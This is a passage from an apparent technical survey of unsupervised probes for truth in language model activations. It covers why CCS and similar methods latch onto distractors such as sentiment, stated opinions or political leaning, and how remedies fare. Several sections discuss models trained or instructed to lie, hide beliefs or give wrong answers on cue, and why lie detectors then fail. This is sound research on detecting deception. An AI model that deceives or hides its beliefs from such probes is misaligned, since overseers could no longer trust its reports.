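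In the two-number example, where the distractor is twice as strong as truth, the runs would form two groups that agree with each other on only half of the questions. The chance that ten runs all land in the same group is about 3%, so the user would almost certainly notice the split. But if the distractor were ten times as strong as truth, there is about a 50% chance that all ten runs would find the distractor, and the user would see perfect agreement. This happened on Chinchilla, where CCS learned Alice's stated opinion with no split between seeds. Agreement between runs is therefore only weak evidence that the probe found truth, although disagreement is a useful warning.

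Changing the prompt can catch distractors that depend on the wording. If two phrasings of the same questions lead to different labellings, at least one labelling contains errors, though the user can't tell which.

### The eigenvalues and the COPA case

Solving Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblem gives the candidate directions in order, whereas repeated CCS runs find them by chance. The size of each eigenvalue measures how strongly the two texts of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero along that direction. If the paired texts differed in only one respect, one eigenvalue would stand out from the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern on the Amazon reviews, but two eigenvalues stood out on COPA, and the sizes declined gradually on SNLI. The spectrum was consistently flatter on the datasets where CCS was less reliable.

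COPA shows how to investigate such a spectrum. One of its questions is whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. One text of each contrast pair ends in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2", so they select different events. If one event is pleasant and the other unpleasant, the texts differ in sentiment as well as correctness.

To find out what the top direction encoded, Schouten and Bloem read the examples that lay furthest along it:

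| Situation | Unpleasant option | Position | Pleasant option | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A host serves dinner to guests | The guests go hungry | 3.2 | The guests are gracious | −2.3 |
| A man cuts into a long line | The speaker confronts him | 2.3 | The speaker smiles at him | −2.9 |

In the first row, the more likely effect is the pleasant one, and in the second it is the unpleasant one. A direction that sorts events by sentiment therefore gets one of these questions right and the other wrong, whichever end we take to mean "true". Over the whole dataset, the sentiment direction did little better than guessing, while the second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

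A person recognised the sentiment direction by reading the examples, without using any labels. Recognising it would alone have given a user good reason to try the second direction.

A single large eigenvalue shows only that one feature dominates, and that feature may not be truth. A distractor much stronger than truth would also produce one large eigenvalue. Reading examples may not reveal the mistake either if the distractor is less obvious than sentiment.

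### Altering details that should not matter

A user who suspects a particular distractor can add it to the prompts and measure how often the probe's answers match it, as Farquhar and colleagues did with random words and with Alice's opinion. The user can do this without knowing the right answers, by making a second copy of each question with the opposite opinion and applying the same probe to both copies. A truth probe should give the same answer to both, whereas a probe that follows the opinion will reverse its answer. This test covers only the distractors that somebody has thought of.

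Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, varied the sentences that come before a claim. For a claim about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, for example, a relevant premise is that New York lies in the northern hemisphere. They measured how much such premises changed the probability the probe assigned to the claim. They then replaced the premises with unrelated ones or with random characters, neither of which should affect that probability.

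Several types of probe trained on claims without premises were tested on science questions with Llama-2-7B. Unrelated premises changed the probes' probabilities by about 0.8 to 1.2 times as much as relevant premises did, and random characters by about 0.7 to 1.0 times as much. For one logistic regression probe, relevant premises raised the average probability of the claims they supported from 0.50 to 0.78, so these ratios were not high just because relevant premises had little effect. Probes trained with the premises present did better, with ratios of roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

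The probes may not be the only cause of these failures, because the model's own output was similarly unstable, with ratios of 0.90 and 0.96. If irrelevant text changes the model's assessment of a claim, a probe that accurately measures that assessment will fail the test too.

A probe that passes a test on one kind of text may also fail on another. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that probes generalised well between short conversations that ended in a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

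### Adding "not"

Negating a statement reverses its truth value, so a labelled dataset can be turned into a second one with little extra work by negating its statements and flipping the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used this to test supervised probes on activations from a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The probes were small neural networks trained on simple statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and similar topics. The table gives the range of accuracies over three layers.

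| Topic of the test | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data also included the original versions of the test statements. Accuracy on the test statements was still far below accuracy on the originals.

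A probe that ignored "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right, so its accuracy on negated facts would be 17–19%. The actual probes scored between that and chance (50%), which suggests that they had partly learned whether the statement would be true without the "not".

*Truth is universal*, a post on work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, attributes this failure to a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, g, separates true from false statements in general. The other, s, does so with the opposite sign for negated statements. In the simplest version, with τ = +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, the relevant parts of the activations are

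affirmative: τ(g + s)  and  negated: τ(g − s)

A probe trained only on affirmative statements tends to learn the sum, g + s. If g has length 1, s has length 2 and they are perpendicular, affirmative statements lie at 5τ along this sum, but negated statements lie at −3τ. The probe then gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong.

Schouten and Bloem confirmed the basic picture without labels. They took statements about the locations of cities, each with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation, and solved one eigenproblem for all four versions. The first direction separated true from false statements, the second separated them by their truth before negation, and the third separated them by whether they were negated. If this is right, adding negated statements to the training data should help a probe find g. Levinstein and Herrmann added only about 550,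 compared with roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, which may explain why the improvement was small.

In one experiment, CCS was trained on pairs of a statement and its negation. The loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the three layers reported, but accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned which text contained "not".

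Normalisation should have prevented this, and for a linear probe it largely would, because it gives both groups the same average position along any direction. But the reported figures are for probes with a hidden layer of 100 units, and a nonlinear probe can use other differences between the groups. Other set-ups reportedly had similarly poor accuracy, so nonlinearity is probably not the whole explanation.

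Negation can't rule out every rival concept. Levinstein and Herrmann list several that would match truth on simple data, such as being true and easy to verify online. They point out that the probability that such a concept applies and the probability that it doesn't always sum to one. This doesn't quite show that a probe for the concept would be consistent, because the second text of a contrast pair negates the statement, not the concept. If a true statement is hard to verify, neither it nor its negation is both true and easy to verify, so a probe for this concept would give both texts a low probability and have a high consistency loss. "Most people believe this" is a better rival, since people who accept a statement usually reject its negation.

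### Right answers that the model rejects

To find out which of two concepts a probe follows, we need cases where the concepts imply different labels. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected such cases to separate correct answers from answers that a model considers correct. Four models each answered maths problems and questions about film actors, eight times per question. When a model answered a question both correctly and incorrectly, Lu kept one answer of each kind. The same model then judged whether each answer was correct, and Lu discarded pairs in which either judgement was uncertain.

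The informative answers were the correct ones that the model rejected and the incorrect ones that it endorsed. A probe should score the first group higher if it tracks correctness and the second higher if it tracks the model's own judgement. Lu fitted a direction on one subject using only correctness labels and tested it on the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to score the incorrect answers that the model endorsed higher. Lu took the activations from the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it.

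The probe was trained on labels for correctness but followed a different property. The two properties usually agree, so the average difference between correct and incorrect answers contains both, and the probe follows the stronger one when they disagree. Supervised methods can therefore also favor salient features.

Whether this is a failure depends on the target concept. A confident mistake should count as a yes if the user wants to know what the model believes, and as a no if the user wants correct answers, though it may be unreasonable to expect a probe to correct the model where it is sincerely wrong. Lu also selected the conflicts deliberately and does not estimate how common they are in ordinary use.

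### When two concepts always agree in the training data

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) examines what happens when the training data contain no conflicts. In a simple game, the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks the model for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial so that the letter alone does not reveal the bit.

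With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same. The two concepts therefore have identical labels on ally trials, so fitting a probe for either one gives the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Neither the labels nor high accuracy on more ally trials can show which concept the probe has learned.

With a rival, the two concepts always disagree. If the probe's area under the ROC curve for truth is a, its area for the prescribed answer must be exactly 1 − a. Jayabahu compared probes fitted on ally trials alone with probes fitted on both kinds of trial, using truth labels and final-layer activations:

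| Model | False answers to rivals | Truth score on rival trials, fitted on allies only | Truth score on rival trials, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
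| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row averages three training runs. The last column shows that a linear probe can still recover the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the 0.006 does not mean that training taught the model to hide the truth or to stop representing it. A score far below chance is also evidence that the activations contain information related to truth, since reversing the probe would raise 0.006 to 0.994.

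The models in the last two rows gave all rivals the same answer, whatever the secret bit was. On these models, the ally-only probes still ranked most rival trials correctly, so perfect aliasing doesn't mean that a probe must have learned the wrong concept.

The comparison shows that the truth was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two concepts. The probes fitted on both kinds of trial also had more training data, about 700 examples instead of 350, and that data included labelled rival trials.

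Fitting a new probe for each condition can create a similar illusion. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. New probes fitted on each variant's ally trials scored between 0.080 and 1.000 for truth on rival trials, while one fixed probe from a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, both probes were 100% accurate on ally trials, but on rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986.

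Jayabahu's most important caveat is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which makes simple copying unlikely. But no model reliably deceived rivals in that version, so the main result still depends on the easier game, where the prompt states the bit.

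An unsupervised probe such as CCS can't distinguish truth from what the model intends to output if it is trained only in contexts where the model answers truthfully, because both satisfy the loss equally well. Choosing the probe's sign with known answers from the same contexts doesn't distinguish them either.

### Models trained to be wrong on cue

Researchers can create conflicts by training a model to give wrong answers in a context they control. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and makes a systematic error when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

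In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and applied it to Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by how much of the gap between a low and a high benchmark it recovered. The low benchmark, a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.53, and the high benchmark, a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, had 0.87.

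| Method | Training questions | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 75% |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54% |
| Top principal component | Alice, easy | 54% |
| CCS | All | 15% |
| Top principal component | All | 36% |

(When the questions did not also get harder, logistic regression recovered 89%.)

The last two rows show how people would want to use unsupervised methods, since the target questions need no labels. But adding those questions made the results much worse, probably because Bob's questions add a competing concept, the answer the model is about to give. That answer matches the truth when only Alice appears.

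Alice's questions alone are as ambiguous a training set as Jayabahu's ally trials, but the probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on them mostly followed the truth. The choice of layer explains at least part of the difference. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer that gave nearly the best accuracy on Alice's questions, usually in the middle of the network, and found that probes on later layers sometimes followed the output instead. Jayabahu's ally-only probes also read the true bit in earlier layers and reversed in later ones.

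CCS and the top principal component had an advantage over supervised probes because they rarely switched to tracking the model's output in Bob's contexts, and their accuracy with Alice predicted their accuracy with Bob well. But they were sensitive to prompt format. When Mallen and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a mixture of at least ten question formats, the gap recovered by CCS fell from 67% to about zero. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" restored it to 52%.

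Quirky models also allow a check that doesn't depend on knowing the truth. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from that pattern. This detector was built without any of Bob's questions, but it could distinguish his hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.95 with the best probes and 0.90 with CCS. The detector can show that a model is processing a question unusually, but it can't identify the right answer.

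A model trained to give wrong answers may no longer believe the right ones. A supervised probe recovered the truth almost as well in Bob's contexts (area under the curve 0.862) as in Alice's (0.867). This is enough to test whether a probe gives correct answers when the output is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the model believes something contrary to its output, which matters if the goal is to detect lies.

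In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held a belief contrary to what they said. A model trained to deny a fact may come to accept the denial, or may produce it by reflex. They therefore trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in the final answer. One of these models infers from its training that the user is female and uses feminine grammar in French translations, but when asked, it denies having any idea of the user's gender.

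Three detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that the researchers had requested in the prompt, where 0.5 is guessing. These medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the 13 trained models. A detector that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge that the approach is circular. Researchers have to detect a hidden belief to verify it, so the tests can include only lies that some existing method can already expose.

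### Changing activations along the direction

A probe can extract information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them. Following work by Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann propose that a representation of truth must contain information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be capable of being wrong.

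Interventions test the second condition. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of premises that the text affirmed towards "false", along the direction a probe had found. The same probe then gave a lower probability to claims the premises supported and a higher probability to claims they contradicted. The largest change was about ten percentage points.

This is evidence that the direction plays some part in how the model evaluates later statements, but it doesn't establish which concept the direction represents. Shifting a premise could have the same effect if the direction encoded what the text asserts rather than what is true. A model may also use a distractor, such as Alice's opinion in the prompt where everyone copies Alice, so changing the model's representation of that opinion ought to change the output.

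The most accurate direction may not have the most influence on the model's output. Logistic regression had the highest accuracy in tests by Schouten and colleagues, but shifting activations along its direction had a smaller effect than shifting them along the directions found by other methods. Jayabahu found a sharper contrast in a model instructed to deceive rivals. When the secret bit was 1, adding different amounts of a direction fitted only on trials with allies made the model tell the truth between 16% and 93% of the time. A direction fitted on both kinds of trial detected the truth more accurately, but adding it varied the rate only between 37% and 52%.

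Even a large effect of this kind is ambiguous, because adding the same vector on every trial may simply push the model towards answering 1. A small effect is also inconclusive, since the model may use the information in another layer or in a form that the shift doesn't affect. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires a representation to meet four criteria before it counts as a belief, and cautions against designing probes around just one of them.

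### Where nobody can check the answers

Unsupervised methods are most useful where people lack correct answers to similar questions, but failures can also go unnoticed there. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss. A good score on school maths would be poor evidence that a probe can do this, and its mistakes might stay hidden until they caused serious harm.

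One rival concept, what a careful expert would conclude, is particularly hard to rule out. It agrees with the truth on every question that experts can answer reliably. This is perfect aliasing again, but here nobody can add the equivalent of labelled rival trials, because that would require knowing where the experts are wrong.

Researchers can simulate the situation with sandwiching, an approach that Bowman and colleagues developed in 2022. Non-experts supervise the method, and experts then grade the results. This can reveal a probe that has learned to repeat the non-experts' mistakes, but not one that repeats mistakes the experts share, because the experts would mark those answers as correct.

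## Ways to steer the choice and how well they work

A user who suspects that a probe has learned the wrong concept can try to change which labelling the method selects. Every remedy adds an assumption, for example that rewording a statement doesn't change whether it is true, or that a direction that separates true from false answers on easy questions will also do so on hard ones. How well a remedy works depends on whether its assumption holds for the distractor in question.

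### Normalising within groups of similar questions

The usual normalisation removes the answer word but leaves any match between the answer word and a property of the question, such as a planted "Banana" or "Shed". Laurito and colleagues remove the match by normalising separately among questions that share the property:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Group the averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters and chooses their number itself. Each group must contain at least five pairs.
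3. Within each group, subtract the mean of the "Yes" texts from those texts and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "No" texts.
4. Train CCS on the result, or take the top principal component.

Within the "Banana" group, every text that ends in "positive" is a match and every text that ends in "negative" is a mismatch. Whether a text matches is therefore constant among the "Yes" texts and among the "No" texts, so subtracting each set's mean removes this information.

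The averaging in the first step should keep the normalisation from removing truth. One text in each pair is true and the other false, so their truth values cancel in the average, and the clustering can't use them to sort the questions. Laurito and colleagues point out that this assumes the averages contain no information related to truth, which they think holds in practice but may need further study. Film reviews seem risky because both texts in a pair contain the same review, so the average could still indicate whether the review is favourable. If the algorithm grouped the reviews that way, "positive" would be the right answer throughout one group, and the normalisation would remove truth along with the distractor.

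Small groups cause a milder version of this problem. In a group of five questions with random right answers, all five answers are the same one time in 16, and on average the subtraction removes a fifth of the variance that truth contributes.

Laurito and colleagues tested the method mainly on Mistral-7B, with 50 probes per experiment. With the first two prompts in the table, they repeated Farquhar and colleagues' experiments on film reviews. The third prompt is a question about whether a statement is true or false, and it has no planted distractor.

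| Prompt | Probe | Usual normalisation | Normalisation within groups | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word at the end | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word at the end | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Plain true-or-false question | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |
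| Plain true-or-false question | Top principal component | 66% | 66% | 81% |

The gain on random words is large for both probes. The test was fairly strict, because Laurito and colleagues normalised the test questions in the usual way, which left the planted match in the test activations. The probes could score well only by not relying on it.

The gain on Alice's opinion is harder to interpret. Laurito and colleagues attribute it to removing the opinion, but they also report that only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B tracked Alice's opinion under the usual normalisation. Most were near chance on the review's sentiment. Stopping a few probes from tracking Alice's opinion can hardly explain an average gain of 21 points, so the grouping may have removed something else that was interfering with the probes.

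On the true-or-false questions, instructions to answer literally and avoid myths raised accuracy to between 73% and 79%, regardless of normalisation. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates under a particular prompt. On five other models, the method usually helped with random words and, to a lesser extent, with Alice's opinion, but on Phi-2 it worsened the results for Alice's opinion.

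The method can't correct a probe that is right on most topics and reversed on one. Even if the groups match the topics exactly, a direction for "truth, but reversed for companies" still takes both values within each group, so subtracting the group's means doesn't remove it. Laurito and colleagues tried to test this with the character who is wrong about companies, but they couldn't reproduce the original failure. Most CCS probes on Mistral-7B were accurate under either normalisation, and none consistently gave the reversed answers. The accuracy of the model's own output on company questions, however, fell from 96% to 39%. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the reversed feature is less prominent in Mistral-7B than in the much larger Chinchilla.

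When Canavan and colleagues tried the method on maths problems with a professor's hint, it did not appreciably improve either CCS or principal component analysis. They don't explain why, but the hint may not produce visible groups. "Banana" and "Shed" are different words in a fixed position, whereas following the hint requires working out which of two solutions contains the professor's number. If that relation has little effect on the pair averages, the clustering will sort the problems by something else, and the match between the hint and the answer word will remain.

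### Requiring paraphrases to agree

EleutherAI's VINC-S extends the principal component method and includes the requirement that rewording a statement should not change its truth value. The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision, the four terms in its objective.

The user writes each statement in k ways, with a "Yes" and a "No" version of each. For a direction w, let x⁺ be the average position along w of a statement's k "Yes" versions, and x⁻ the average position of its k "No" versions. VINC-S chooses the w of length 1 that maximises

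αV + βI + γN + ηS

where the user sets the four weights and the terms are as follows.

| Term | Definition | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, V | Var(x⁺) + Var(x⁻) | Statements that lie far apart |
| Invariance, I | Minus the average variance among paraphrases of the same statement, for "Yes" and "No" versions | Paraphrases that lie close together |
| Negation consistency, N | −2 Cov(x⁺, x⁻) | "Yes" and "No" versions on opposite sides |
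| Supervision, S | The variance between the average labelled true text and the average labelled false text | Separating known truths from known falsehoods |

When α = γ and the other two weights are zero, this is the top principal component of the differences after they are averaged over paraphrases.

The invariance term can exclude distractors that vary across paraphrases of a statement, but not those that stay the same. Suppose each statement has ten paraphrases, and consider only the "Yes" versions. Truth puts all ten at +1 or all ten at −1. Political leaning also keeps them together, at +2 or −2, while a feature of the wording puts each paraphrase at +2 or −2 at random.

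| Feature | Variance between statements | Variance among paraphrases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wording | 0.4 | 3.6 | −3.2 |
| Political leaning | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The invariance term heavily penalises the wording feature but does not penalise political leaning or what most people believe, because neither changes when the statement is rephrased. The table also shows that the term may be partly redundant, since averaging over ten paraphrases already reduces the variance of the wording feature from 4 to 0.4, which is less than that of truth.

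EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, which make systematic errors when cued. Settings with and without the paraphrase term tied for the best area under the ROC curve, 0.648. A simple supervised method, which uses the direction from the average false text to the average true one, reached 0.63. EleutherAI concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and that the supervision term was no better than the variance term.

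Paraphrases are unlikely to help on this benchmark, because rewording a question doesn't remove the main distractor. A model that accepts sums whose first digit is one too high will presumably do so however the question is phrased. EleutherAI also notes that Burns and others found paraphrase invariance unhelpful in 2023, when they trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. EleutherAI still thinks the idea is worth trying again, because the argument for it is more likely to hold for more capable models.

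### How many labels it takes to choose

A user can collect several candidate labellings and use a few known answers to pick one, instead of trying to make the probe find the true labelling first. Suppose there are K candidates, and exactly one of them labels every question correctly. If the user can always find a question that splits the remaining candidates evenly, each known answer rules out half of them, so the user needs about log₂ K answers. That is 5 for 20 candidates and 10 for 1,024. If any candidate might also have its true and false labels swapped, the list is twice as long and the user needs one more answer.

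This takes far fewer answers than labelling a whole dataset, which needs one per question. The reduction comes from the method that narrowed the possible labellings to K, and it helps only if the right labelling is among those K.

The estimate also assumes that the candidates disagree on the labelled questions. Suppose a user picks the questions to label at random. If 20 candidates are unrelated, 9 labels rule out all 19 wrong ones with a probability above 95%. But if two candidates differ on only 1% of the questions, the user needs 299 labels for a 95% chance of labelling even one question on which they differ.

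Real candidates all make some mistakes, so a single wrong answer is no reason to discard one. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, prove how many random labels are enough to find the most accurate of N candidates with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 [ln(2N) + ln(1/δ)] / Δ²

Here Δ is the gap in accuracy between the best candidate and the second best. For 20 candidates and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives these numbers:

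| Gap in accuracy | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|
| 50 points | 54 |
| 20 points | 335 |
| 5 points | about 5,300 |
| 1 point | about 134,000 |

These numbers are worst-case guarantees, and fewer labels will often be enough. The requirement depends much more on the gap than on the number of candidates. With a gap of 20 points, going from 20 candidates to 1,000 raises it only from 335 labels to 530, but it grows without limit as the gap approaches zero. The proof also assumes that the labels come from the target questions, which users of unsupervised probes generally can't label.

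### Getting candidates that differ

Training the same method with several seeds may not produce a useful list, because every run might find the same distractor. Lee and colleagues studied this problem in image classification. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, so a classifier can get all the training labels right by recognising either the animal or the background. One labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would settle which it should use.

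Lee and colleagues train one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head must fit the labelled training data, but the heads' predictions on unlabelled target data must be nearly statistically independent. The method requires independence rather than disagreement because one head could reverse every answer of another and still use the same feature. The user then labels the target examples on which the heads differ most and keeps the most accurate head.

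One test of the method uses photographs of birds. In the training images, waterbirds always appear against water and landbirds against land. With two heads and 16 labels, the method reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. Two separately trained networks reached only 36.0%, even with the same selection step, so the labels were of little use without candidates that relied on different features. In another test, with two heads and images that combined a digit with a vehicle, a single well-chosen label was enough to pick the better head, while choosing labels at random worked with about 32.

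These experiments start with correct training labels, which a CCS user doesn't have, and their results may not carry over to language models. But principal component analysis provides a ready-made list of candidates whose scores are uncorrelated. On COPA, the second component was much more accurate than the first, and a modest number of labels could have identified it.

### Combining many weak probes

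Canavan and colleagues combined candidates instead of keeping only one. They computed a weighted sum of the scores from 128 or 256 random probes, or from the same number of leading principal components, and chose the weights in one of two ways.

The first way, consensus weighting, needs no labels. It adds the probes one at a time. A probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training questions, and −1 otherwise, so that probes with opposite signs don't cancel each other out. The second way uses an easy labelled set of statements about which of two numbers is larger. Each probe's weight is proportional to exp(A/0.1), where A is its area under the ROC curve on the easy set. A probe with an area of 0.9 therefore gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance (0.5), but a probe with an area of 0.6 gets only 2.7 times the weight. A distractor at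 chance on the easy set would still contribute more to the total than the 0.6 probe if its scores were spread three times as widely.

A weighted sum of linear probes is a linear probe, so these ensembles can't express any labelling that a single probe couldn't. They only change which direction the method selects. There is no particular reason to expect consensus weighting to select truth. In the two-number example, about 70% of random directions already label examples according to the distractor, so a consensus will usually form around it.

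On LIAR, the answers of every method except ensembles of principal components matched political leaning better than the facts that the prompt asked about. The ensembles are the clearest success among the new methods that Canavan and colleagues tried, but a method that was near chance on both sets of labels would also have passed this comparison. The ensembles also seem to have succeeded with both kinds of weighting, in which case the easy labels can't have made the difference.

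The same ensembles failed on Civil Comments. On a mixture of maths problems and political opinions, the ensemble weighted by easy questions ranked the maths solutions poorly. In their summary, Canavan and colleagues write that ensembles improve performance "occasionally (but not reliably)".

Canavan and colleagues also tried rescaling the probes so that each one's scores had the same variance, because they worried that probes pointing in high-variance directions would dominate the ensemble. On the maths problems with a professor's hint, the rescaling reduced accuracy. Perhaps variance was a useful sign of which probes carried any information, and equal scaling gave more influence to probes that mostly carried noise.

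### Training on easy and hard questions together

Training can also use the easy labels directly. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the number comparisons. They hoped the first would find concepts prominent in the hard questions and the second would exclude the irrelevant ones. The supervised loss also fixes the sign, at least on the easy questions.

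But the supervised loss can exclude a distractor only if the distractor affects the probe's answers on the easy questions. A comparison of two numbers has no political leaning. Suppose that the easy texts have activations of (±1, 0), with truth in the first coordinate and nothing in the second, while the hard texts have (±1, ±2) as before. A probe with weights (2, 0) gives every easy text a probability of 0.88 for the right answer and has a CCS loss of 0.014 on the hard questions. Changing the weights to (2, 10) leaves the easy answers exactly as they were and reduces the CCS loss almost to zero. The new probe still gets every number comparison right, but it answers every hard question according to the distractor. (If the length of the weights were fixed, any weight on the distractor would come at the expense of the easy questions, which would favour truth.)

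The experiments fit this concern. The mixed probes followed political leaning on LIAR and toxicity on Civil Comments, as most other methods did. On Ctrl-Z, the dataset of harmless and malicious computer commands, adding the CCS loss worsened the results. When nearly all the training examples were safe, the unlabelled set was so unbalanced that using it hurt performance. Neither the mixed probes nor the ensembles weighted by easy questions exceeded an area under the ROC curve of 0.75, well below the 0.87 that number comparisons alone had achieved with the larger Llama.

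Canavan and colleagues suggested, but did not test, using a weak classifier to guess the labels and then resampling the training set to balance it. This would do little to balance the set when the target is rare. Suppose that 1% of the examples are malicious and the classifier labels 80% of each kind correctly. Only about 4% of the examples it flags would be malicious, so a training set with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged examples would be only about 2% malicious.

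### When the easy questions cannot separate truth from human belief

Easy labels can't distinguish two candidates that give the same answers to all the easy questions. Truth and "what people believe" agree on these questions almost by definition, because people call a question easy when they know the answer. In the formula from Lee and colleagues, Δ is then zero on the easy questions, however large it may be on the hard ones, so no number of easy labels is enough.

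Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose labellers get ten of 500 easy questions wrong because they share a misconception. A probe that tracks human belief will score 100%, while one that tracks truth will score 98%. The user will choose the probe that tracks human belief, and labelling more questions of the same kind will only make this choice look better supported.

A few labels on questions that most people get wrong, or used to get wrong, do more to steer the choice than thousands of labels on number comparisons. Correct answers to questions about common misconceptions distinguish truth from popular belief, and the outcomes of events that nobody could foresee distinguish it from what forecasters expected. But these labels rule out only the beliefs they contradict. An answer set that follows the best current expert opinion would pass a test on old misconceptions, because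 experts no longer hold them.

Burns proposed choosing the candidate that remains confident on questions no person can answer. This would require no labels, but it assumes that confidence indicates knowledge. Canavan and colleagues found confident scores for political opinions, which have no right answer, and this counts against that assumption.

A user who can't choose between the candidates can accept only the answers they all agree on. If the right labelling is among them, every accepted answer is correct, but most questions may go unanswered. Five balanced, independent candidates would all agree on only one question in 16.
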